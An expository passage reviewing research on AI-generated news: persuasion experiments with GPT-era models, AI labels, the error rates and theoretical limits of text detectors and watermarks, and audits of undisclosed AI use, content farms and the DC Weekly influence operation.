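This may explain why propaganda worked so well here when GPT-2's stories had hardly moved opinions on foreign policy. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Few participants would have had a firm view about that, so a single article could give them one. But people decide whether the United States should be tougher on North Korea based on party loyalty and years of news. The difference could also come from the models, since GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2.

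### True and false claims

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested both true and false messages, because an experiment that uses only propaganda cannot show whether machine writing makes people more gullible or makes every message more convincing. Their 697 participants judged tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Of the 220 tweets, half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and each group had equal numbers of true and false tweets.

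| | Tweets by people | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets that participants believed | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets that participants believed | 8% | 11% |
| Difference | 64 points | 73 points |

People believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than false tweets written by humans, by 3 points, and its true tweets more often by 12 points. Public discussion of the experiment that mentions only the false tweets leaves out the larger effect. As with detection, readers' ability to judge depends on the difference between how often they believe true tweets and how often they believe false ones. That difference was larger for GPT-3, so participants were better at separating truth from falsehood when the machine had written the tweets, even though they could not tell which tweets those were.

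The comparison somewhat favors GPT-3. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for false tweets, it produced them in only 80 of 102 attempts, and the researchers discarded the failures. They also used the human tweets as they found them, whereas GPT-3 wrote each of its tweets to make one clear point. Participants took about 29 seconds to judge a true tweet by a person and 21 seconds to judge one by GPT-3, which suggests that the human tweets were harder to understand.

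Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, got the opposite result for false claims. They showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten from GPT-4 and ten that people had made up. The participants, who did not know that all the statements were false, rated GPT-4's 19.67% less accurate on average and judged 36.3% of them accurate, compared with 49.6% of the human ones.

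Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the kind of text explains the conflict. People make grammatical mistakes in tweets, and readers may take these as a sign of falsehood, but news is mostly free of such mistakes whoever writes it. The way they collected the statements may matter more. The human ones came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, and fact-checkers tend to examine claims that have already spread. GPT-4's came from a prompt that simply asked for an incorrect statement about COVID-19. One human-written item, about a federal agency proposing martial law, reads like a real headline. GPT-4 produced the claim that the disease is less deadly than flu, which many participants had probably already heard refuted. A fairer comparison would have used successful falsehoods from both sources.

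Participants were about equally willing to share GPT-4's statements (11.94%) and the human ones (11.59%). The correlation between how accurate a statement seemed and willingness to share it was only 0.16, so perceived accuracy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in sharing. A less believable falsehood may therefore spread just as far as a more believable one.

Neither experiment used full news articles. A tweet or a single sentence leaves little room for contradictions and contains few names and details for a reader to check.

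### The effect of an AI label

In most of these experiments, participants did not know that a machine had written what they read. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested the effect of labeling such text in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. In mid-2024 they surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most online experiments. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page that looked like the BBC News site. For about half of the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

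The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. Support for the policy fell by 0.022 points, which was not statistically significant, and general concern about misinformation did not rise. Based on the p-value for policy support, the true drop could be up to about 0.11 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

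The label reduced perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and by roughly 0.24 points among the others. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. They suggest that it made AI seem more normal. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024 as people have become used to such tools, but confirming that would require repeating the experiment.

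Many readers will take a label identifying an article as machine-written as a warning that it may be false. Suppose that 90 of a site's 100 labeled articles are accurate, and that the label makes 5% of readers stop believing any given article. A person who reads all 100 would then, on average, reject 4.5 accurate articles and 0.5 false ones because of the label. Wang and colleagues raise a second risk, that readers will trust false unlabeled articles too much because they assume a person wrote them. Propagandists have a strong incentive to leave the label off, so honest publishers would suffer most of the loss of trust.

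Readers may also overestimate what the label means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people doubted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper that used a chatbot to shorten a reporter's story could lose as much trust as one that published false claims the chatbot made up.

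More detailed labels might reduce this misunderstanding, but they are hard to word. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) includes a notice that an AI tool added "an extra layer to the editing process" shortly before publication. A reader can't tell whether the tool corrected a comma or rewrote the article. In the same experiment, ChatGPT made very small changes to some articles and did much more in others, and a single "AI" icon wouldn't distinguish between them.

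### One article and lasting belief

The propaganda experiments measured agreement immediately after people read an article and did not follow up weeks later to see whether it lasted. Ethical rules make such a follow-up difficult. Goldstein and colleagues told participants at the end of the survey that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false, and Bashardoust and colleagues told theirs that every statement was false. Asking the same people again a month later would measure the effects of both the correction and the article.

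A survey probably overstates the effect of a single article in ordinary life. Participants have to read an article they might otherwise have scrolled past, no other source contradicts it, and they answer while the text is fresh in their minds. They are also unusually attentive. Of the 3,610 people Bashardoust and colleagues recruited, only 1,185 finished the survey and passed the attention checks.

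How much propaganda changes national opinion also depends on how many people read it and how long the effect lasts. GPT-3's propaganda raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points among those who read it. If one American in 100 read such an article, and a fifth of the effect remained after a month, agreement across the country would then be about 0.04 points higher. Both fractions are invented for illustration, and a survey experiment can't measure either of them.

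Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimate may be too low, because models have improved and a campaign can show people many articles that make the same claim in different words. Repetition could well strengthen a belief, but ten articles are unlikely to have ten times the effect of one. Their comparison between human and machine propaganda is more reliable than either figure alone, because readers saw both kinds under the same artificial conditions.

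Propaganda can also succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Kreps and McCain point out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that people tend to choose outlets that share their views, and that the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election aimed to entrench divisions rather than convert people. Another possible aim, they write, is to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening to the news at all. To detect either effect, researchers would have to measure over months of exposure how strongly people hold their existing views and how much news they still follow.

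## Automatic detectors and their error rates

Skilled readers can recognize most machine-written articles, but no platform could hire enough of them to check everything it carries. A detector is a program that scores a text and flags it as machine-written if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags, and a miss is a machine-written text that it passes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so judging a detector requires both rates.

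Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, criticizes Pangram, a company that sells a widely used detector, for advertising its miss rate and false positive rate separately. One Pangram case study reports only misses (2 of 1,000 texts from a Gemini model), while another reports only false positives (none in 25,996 student essays). A program could avoid all misses by labeling every text "machine", or all false positives by labeling every text "human", so neither rate alone shows how well a detector works.

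### How detectors judge a text

Many detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect texts of known origin, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the human texts from the machine ones. In the simplest kind, each word has a weight:

score = b + Σ (weight of word i × count of word i)

where b is a constant. Words that a model overuses get positive weights, and words that people use more get negative ones. Stronger classifiers start from a language model, which already takes account of word order and context, and fine-tune it on the labeled texts. The research group Epoch AI describes Pangram's detector as a trained neural network whose developers rely on "hard-negative mining". This means finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and training it further on them.

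Zero-shot detectors need no labeled examples. They run a language model over a text to test whether its words are unusually predictable. GLTR shows the results to a human reader as colors, while newer tools combine them into a single score. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity under one model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first (*AEyeDE*, 2026). A story about English-speaking unicorns would have high perplexity under any model, whoever wrote it, and the division partly cancels that effect. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

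The accuracy of perplexity tests depends on the decoding method. Text generated by pure sampling from GPT-2 had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, so a rule that flags low perplexity would classify it as human.

General-purpose chat models have recently become good detectors too. Desai and colleagues used the same prompt to have 72 models identify who had written a text's prose and who had supplied its ideas. Accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These models also explain their answers, though not always soundly. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before 2022. On machine-written prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used that argument.

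### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a program adds while it generates text. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding token at each step to split the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half. Anyone with the key can later repeat the splits and count how many tokens fall in the favored halves. A human-written text of 200 tokens should have about 100 in the favored halves. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would have 130 or more, so a text with that many almost certainly carries the watermark.

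This test does not depend on models having a recognizable style, but it requires the developer to add a watermark. Anyone who runs an open model can leave it out, so a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. Short texts contain few tokens to count, and passages with little choice of words, such as official titles, carry almost no signal. Emily argues that the world would look different if lawmakers had required watermarks at the source, with large penalties for systems that lacked them.

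A provenance record is a statement of where a text came from. For example, a newspaper can attach to an article a digital signature that only it can produce, so readers can check that the article came from that newspaper and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show how the newspaper wrote the article, and it is lost when a reader copies the words into a social media post.

Solaiman and colleagues note that platforms also record how long someone took to write a post, how many accounts share an internet address, and how accounts are connected. They expected this information to remain central to fighting abuse however well detectors worked. It also helps against campaigns whose posts are all written by people, which a text detector would not flag.

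### Detectors for GPT-2 and GROVER

OpenAI's first GPT-2 detector classified text by its counts of single words and pairs of adjacent words. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on an even mixture of GPT-2 samples and WebText pages. On text sampled without truncation, its accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest GPT-2 to 74% for the largest. On text produced with top-k sampling (k = 40), its accuracy was 97% for the smallest and 93% for the largest. Truncation made the text easier to detect because it distorts how often common words appear, as Ippolito and colleagues also found.

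They also tried a zero-shot test that used only the total probability GPT-2 gave to a text. It was right 83% to 85% of the time on text generated with top-k sampling, less accurate than a detector based on word counts.

OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a language model designed to predict missing words rather than write text. After fine-tuning, it recognized output from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy passed 90% for texts of roughly 100 tokens, or 70 English words, and kept rising with length.

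That 95% depended on the training examples. A RoBERTa detector trained on top-k samples from the largest GPT-2 was right 99% of the time on similar samples, but only 50% of the time on text from pure sampling, no better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognize top-k sampling rather than GPT-2. Training on nucleus samples with a range of thresholds mostly fixed this, giving 94% to 96% accuracy on all three decoding methods. Detectors trained on large models also worked well on small ones, but detectors trained on small models worked less well on large ones, which suggested that larger models would be harder to detect.

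Zellers and colleagues used GROVER to detect news articles it had generated. They trained each detector on 5,000 GROVER articles and 5,000 human-written ones, then tested it on 8,000 more. The largest GROVER detector was 92% accurate against a generator of the same size. Their summary gives 73% for the best other detectors, but in the detailed results none of these exceeded about 70% against the largest generator. Accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the GROVER detector and was generally above 98% when it was smaller.

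"Defending Against Neural Fake News" concluded that a generator is the best detector of its own text, and used this as an argument for releasing such models. But in tests by Solaiman and colleagues, RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, beat detectors built from a GPT-2 of the same size. GROVER also had an advantage that detectors rarely have, because the detector and the generator were near-copies, taken from a single training run after 700,000 and 800,000 steps. When only a few articles from the largest generator were available for training, the detector's accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from a smaller GROVER raised it to about 78%.

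### The double bind

Zellers and colleagues attribute GROVER's success as a detector to the traces left by both pure and truncated sampling. Pure sampling sometimes selects low-probability words, and the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Truncation limits this drift by excluding those words, but human writers do use them, so their absence is also detectable.

With nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, every token comes from the likeliest 96% of the model's distribution. If each token in a human text falls within that range with a probability of 0.96, the chance that all n tokens do is

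0.96ⁿ

The chance that a 200-token human text contains no tokens from the tail is about 0.03%, so a text of that length with none is almost certainly not human. A single token from the tail rules out nucleus sampling at that threshold.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates the contrast because the nucleus often holds more than 96% of the probability. A single token can account for 99%. If human tokens fell inside the nucleus 99% of the time on average, 13% of 200-token human texts would have no tokens outside it, but fewer than 1% of 500-token texts would.

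The detector must also estimate where the generator's tail of unlikely words begins, and only a similar model can do this accurately. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is why GROVER detected machine-written articles better than BERT, whose predictions differ more from the generator's. Detection was hardest with p between about 0.94 and 0.98, where the text had drifted less but the missing tail was still small. Even in that range, the largest GROVER could distinguish most machine-written articles from human-written ones.

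### Commercial detectors since 2025

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles averaging 460 words. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the results for news, with the range of misses across the four models.

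| Detector | Human news flagged | Machine news missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% | 0–1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 78% | 6–14% |

RoBERTa detectors scored about 95% on GPT-2 text in 2019. On news from 2025, one RoBERTa detector did worse than chance, usually rating human-written articles as more likely to be machine-written than articles a machine had written.

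The table makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to give the best result on the same texts they used for testing. The choice of threshold mattered a lot for OriginalityAI, which missed 37% of all the passages by Claude Opus 4 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. Its chosen threshold for novels was 0.003, a value nobody would have guessed without knowing which passages were machine-written. Pangram was accurate even at a threshold of 0.5, where it flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the machine ones.

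Epoch AI repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer models and each detector's default settings. Its 495 human passages, all from before 2022, came from blogs, fiction and scientific papers by 99 authors, and none were news. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and OriginalityAI flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three detectors missed 1% or less of the text that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from plain prompts. When Epoch AI disguised the machine text, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of it. Jabarian and Imas also found that disguise could cut GPTZero's detection rate by half or more but barely affected Pangram's.

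A detector that makes no errors in a test may still make them elsewhere. If its true false positive rate is r, the chance that it passes n independent human texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so a clean result on 495 passages is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. The true limit is higher, because five passages by one author are not independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero passed all 200 human texts, but a sample of that size cannot distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 1%.

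Larger tests give a narrower range of error rates. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 and a prompted Gemini 4 Carbon on 36,427 documents they had assembled from 24 collections, and each detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the study's authors works for Pangram, but independent researchers got a similar result. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

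A University of Florida team concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" (University of Florida, 2026). A low average error rate does not show that a detector is suitable for these uses, because a person facing an accusation needs to know how it performs on writing like theirs.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Visokay and colleagues also tested a free detector from Pangram, which they set to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the writing. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged none of the pages in its sample that the free version had wrongly flagged.

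Test collections can also overstate how much a detector catches. When Visokay and colleagues removed test texts that the free detector had trained on, its detection rate for fully machine-written English fell from 90% to 73%. Emily warns about this kind of overlap between training and test data.

Detectors do worse on languages other than English. The free Pangram detector caught 36% of machine-written texts in other languages, compared with 71% for Pangram 4. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a public detector trained on English flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-written. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of English text. In *CrisisFake* (2026), one detector flagged 39% of machine-written social media posts about disasters and 38% of human-written ones.

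Sometimes a detector can tell machine text from human text but has its threshold in the wrong place. Researchers check for this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a detector reached an AUROC of 0.995 on an unfamiliar kind of short text, but at its default threshold it caught only 48% of the machine-written examples. All the scores had shifted, so a new threshold would have solved most of the problem. Finding that threshold requires texts of the new kind whose authorship is known, and a newsroom may not have any.

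A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 2% of human texts score higher than every machine text, and the other 98% score lower than every machine text. The AUROC is 0.98, but if the newsroom accepts a false positive rate of at most 1%, the detector catches no machine texts. *ARB* (2026) therefore mainly reports the share of machine texts that a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%.

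### Short, edited and mixed articles

Short texts give a detector less evidence. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the genre, and OriginalityAI returned no score for some passages. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4's detection rate still depended heavily on length. Automatic detectors are therefore poorly suited to headlines and news alerts.

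The machine learning conference NeurIPS, which used the detector Pangram to screen submissions, explains that Pangram divides a paper into windows and flags any window with a machine probability above 0.75. The final score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that every window seemed to contain some machine-written text, but a machine may not have written every word.

The choice of excerpt can reverse a detector's verdict. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) reports testing an essay of about 5,000 words that he says he wrote without AI. Pangram classified the whole essay as fully human, but classified one section of about 300 words, submitted alone, as fully machine-written. When he split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified them as human. This is one case, and only his word supports the claim that he wrote the essay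 without AI, but the verdicts contradict one another regardless of who wrote it.

Edited text is harder still to classify, partly because there is no agreed rule for labeling it. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model as machine prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. If a reporter has a chatbot correct the grammar in a finished article, flagging the article would be a correct detection under the first definition and a false positive under the second.

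In *SnapJudge*, Pangram's free detector flagged 13% of texts with minor polishing and 65% of those with major polishing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates for lightly edited scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the editing must have caused its flags on their edited versions.

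Some detectors offer a third verdict, "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were counted as AI use. An editor who treats every "mixed" verdict as proof of AI use would wrongly flag human writing much more often than the advertised error rates suggest.

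### What a flag means

The false positive rate is the chance that a detector flags a human-written article. An editor looking at a flagged article needs to know the chance that a machine wrote it, which also depends on how common machine-written articles are.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on both its error rates and the proportion of articles that are machine-written. For example, suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 2% checks 10,000 articles. If 9% are machine-written, it flags 882 of the 900 machine-written articles and 91 of the 9,100 human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are machine-written, the same detector flags 98 of the 100 machine-written articles and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about half of its flags are correct.

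The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, still with 2% misses.

| False positive rate | Flags that are right if 9% of articles are machine-written | Flags that are right if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 17% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

When 9% of articles are machine-written, misses affect the accuracy of a detector's flags much less than false positives do. If the detector with a 1% false positive rate missed half of the machine articles instead of 2%, its flags would still be right 83% of the time. A newsroom that wants to avoid false accusations should therefore accept more misses in exchange for fewer false positives.

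If Pangram's false positive rate on ordinary English news is really near 0.01%, the share of articles that are machine-written hardly affects how reliable its flags are. But the free version has a false positive rate of 28.5% on bilingual pages. At that rate, three out of four flags would be wrong even if 9% of the texts were machine-written.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars and the free Pangram detector on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. That is 0.3% of pages, compared with roughly a tenth flagged by the free Pangram detector alone. A second detector from the same company helps less. Pangram 4 and the free version, for example, tended to miss the same machine-written texts.

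Someone who wants to know only what share of many articles is machine-written can correct for errors without knowing which flags are wrong:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example, the detector flags 9.73% of articles, and (9.73 − 1) / (98 − 1) gives the true share of 9%. The correction works only if the error rates come from similar articles, so Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on old web pages rather than on standard test collections.

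### Whether better models will defeat detection

In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues already expected that a model able to reproduce the distribution of human text would defeat any detector that looked only at the text. Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2023. It uses a quantity called total variation distance, d, which is the largest possible difference between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that any rule could flag. They proved that for every detector

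AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

If d is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of machine texts. As d approaches zero, the highest possible AUROC approaches 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that the bound applies to a single text of a given length. If machine and human writing differ at all, more text provides more evidence. Suppose some feature appears in 55% of machine-written passages and 45% of human ones, which gives a d of 0.1. A detector that sees one passage can be right only 55% of the time. If it counts how many of 100 independent passages from one source have the feature, it can be right about 84% of the time. With 400 passages, it can be right about 98% of the time.

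Both results are mathematically sound, but they answer different questions. A reader with one 200-word news item cannot get 399 more, but a platform investigating a website often can, and a detector that misses most machine-written articles may be enough for it. Solaiman and colleagues describe work at the Middlebury Institute in which GROVER caught only a small percentage of text from specially trained versions of GPT-2 but flagged almost no human text. A detector that catches 2% of machine articles and has a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag about ten articles on a machine-written site of 500, and most likely none on a human-written site of the same size.

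That reasoning requires errors on different articles to be independent, but the false positives that Visokay and colleagues found clustered by website. A page template that causes one false positive could cause 500, and the count would then look like overwhelming evidence.

The premise of the theorem has not held so far for ordinary chat models. A detector that catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones is evidence that d is at least about 0.97 for those texts. Models have become far more capable since GPT-2 without becoming statistically closer to human writers, probably because developers train them to be helpful and clear rather than to write like a random person on the web. Cao and colleagues' finding that post-training raises a model's loss on human text supports this explanation. The gap may not last, however, and the higher miss rates on disguised text show that it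 is narrower when someone tries to hide a text's origin.

### Why a detector does not test truth

None of these methods compares an article with the events it describes. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely mainly on "distributional features rather than evidence". If a report says that a council approved a budget by seven votes to five, swapping the two numbers makes the report false but hardly changes its vocabulary, sentence structure or perplexity. Such a detector would give both versions nearly the same score.

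Using a detector to remove false news could therefore do more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of machine-written articles and 2% of human-written ones are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 articles, 9% of them machine-written, 272 would then be false. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about 90 of these, along with 883 accurate articles. The other 182 false articles, nearly all written by people, would stay up.

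## Machine-written news found in circulation

Detectors cannot pick out false articles, but they can estimate what share of a large collection is machine-written. Researchers have found machine-written news in newspapers that do not disclose it, on content farms that mass-produce articles for advertising money, and on propaganda sites meant to deceive. These need separate counts, because a single total would mix automated weather reports in local papers with invented scandals on sites posing as local papers.

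### Newspapers that do not say so

Hanley and Durumeric (2023) made an early large count of machine-written news in *Machine-Made Media*. They ran a detector on 15.46 million articles that 3,074 news sites published between January 2022 and May 2023. Other researchers had already labeled 1,059 of the sites unreliable. The detector was a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on examples from 19 text generators, including GROVER and GPT-3.5.

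| Sites | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, May 2023 | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.88% | 1.39% | 0.5 | 57% |
| Unreliable | 0.39% | 2.22% | 1.8 | 474% |

The 474% increase looks large mainly because the starting share was tiny. In tests, Hanley and Durumeric set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%, which is higher than either starting share, so most of the articles it flagged from January 2022 could be mistakes. A steady error rate roughly cancels out when the starting share is subtracted from the later one, so the rise in percentage points is more reliable.

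Some of the early flags were probably correct, since Bloomberg and the Associated Press were using software to write routine reports by 2019. Flagged articles on mainstream sites were largely about business and finance, while topics on unreliable sites included the war in Ukraine and COVID-19. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share of articles flagged rose on small sites and unreliable ones, but large mainstream sites had no matching increase.

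Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The detector Pangram labeled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in all. The 5.2% is more comparable to the figures from Hanley and Durumeric, who tried to count only articles that a machine had largely written. But the two studies used different detectors and newspapers, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure growth.

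Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, is one of the audit's authors, which makes outside checks more important. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, false positives would account for about 0.1 of the 9.1 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 news articles, the rival detector GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78.4% of its "AI-generated" ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of it, close to Pangram's 9.1%, though the two detectors would differ on some of the articles flagged.

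AI use was more common in smaller newspapers and in languages other than English. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. It flagged 8% of English articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation of human reporting probably isn't the main cause of the language difference. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, translation usually made Pangram less likely to flag an article.

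Over the summer, Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles and 4.6% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Guest writers such as politicians and executives accounted for many of the flagged opinion pieces, and the papers' veteran columnists for almost none.

Newspapers seldom tell readers when AI helped write an article. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions, and two banned it. But a flag doesn't show how AI was used, so it doesn't establish what a newspaper should have disclosed. A reporter may have written a "mixed" article and had a chatbot rework a few paragraphs, and some human-written articles quote statements that a source apparently generated with AI.

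Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one invented or wrong claim, such as a fabricated quotation or an incorrect statistic, in 41% of the articles labeled AI-generated and 5% of those labeled human-written. Small papers use AI more and have fewer editors to catch mistakes, which may explain part of the gap.

If both rates held across the whole collection, most of the articles with such errors would still be written by humans. Human-written articles with these errors would make up about 4.5% of everything published (90.9% × 5%), and AI-generated ones about 2% (5.2% × 41%). The 4.5% estimate is rough because it depends on five articles.

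### Content farms

One of the newspapers in the audit, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of machine-written articles under the names of invented reporters. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, calls such a site an AI content farm. NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006 of them by March 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, and reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month. At that rate the whole list would have taken ten months or less to accumulate, so either the number of sites is growing faster than before or NewsGuard has become better at finding them.

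Its methods have changed. For the first count, in spring 2023, analysts searched the web for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. They found 49 sites, and 125 a few weeks later, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*. Now Pangram's detector screens sites automatically and analysts review the results. A site that deleted its stray chatbot messages could have escaped the old search but not the new one, so part of the rise from 49 to 3,006 reflects better detection.

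The definition matters too. NewsGuard's public tracker, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues' *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, sets four conditions:

1. A machine produces a substantial portion of the content.
2. The site publishes it without significant human oversight.
3. An average reader could assume that people wrote it.
4. The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

In its announcement of the new detection system, NewsGuard lists only three conditions, leaving out the lack of oversight. Without that condition, a real local newspaper that relies on a chatbot without saying so could qualify.

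Most content farms seem to want advertising money. Automated systems place ads on them without regard to quality, so a site can earn something from almost any visitor. In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the page carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. Whoever ran the site may not have cared whether the story was true, which would distinguish it from propaganda, though it misinforms readers just as much.

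Content farms and propaganda overlap. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it has identified, about one in eight, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Russian state media also repeated a made-up claim from the content farm CitizenWatchReport that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine.

A separate count suggests that NewsGuard's list is far from complete. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. Manach may use a looser definition, but a gap that large shows how much any count depends on who does the counting and what methods they use.

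Fewer than 300 operators run most of Manach's sites, an average of at least 25 each. Many of the articles translate or paraphrase real journalism. A paraphrase of an accurate report may well be accurate, in which case it mainly harms the newspaper that paid for the reporting.

### DC Weekly

The best-documented propaganda case is DC Weekly, a site that looked like a small American news outlet, with a professional layout, new stories every day and fictitious journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack and colleagues had already downloaded its archive, and they analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

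The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. According to one, President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted and do not attribute them to a language model. The thousands of other articles were probably there to make the site look like a working news site to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story.

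Until September 2023, the operators copied these background stories almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with "DC Weekly". On 20 September they began using a language model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The wording no longer matched any source, but the facts, quotations and images still did.

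The published text sometimes included the model's notes. According to one, the article favored Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively, in line with the model's instructions. Others contained scores, such as 75 for a story about alleged abuses at the American tax agency. The operators were apparently using the model to choose stories as well as to rewrite them.

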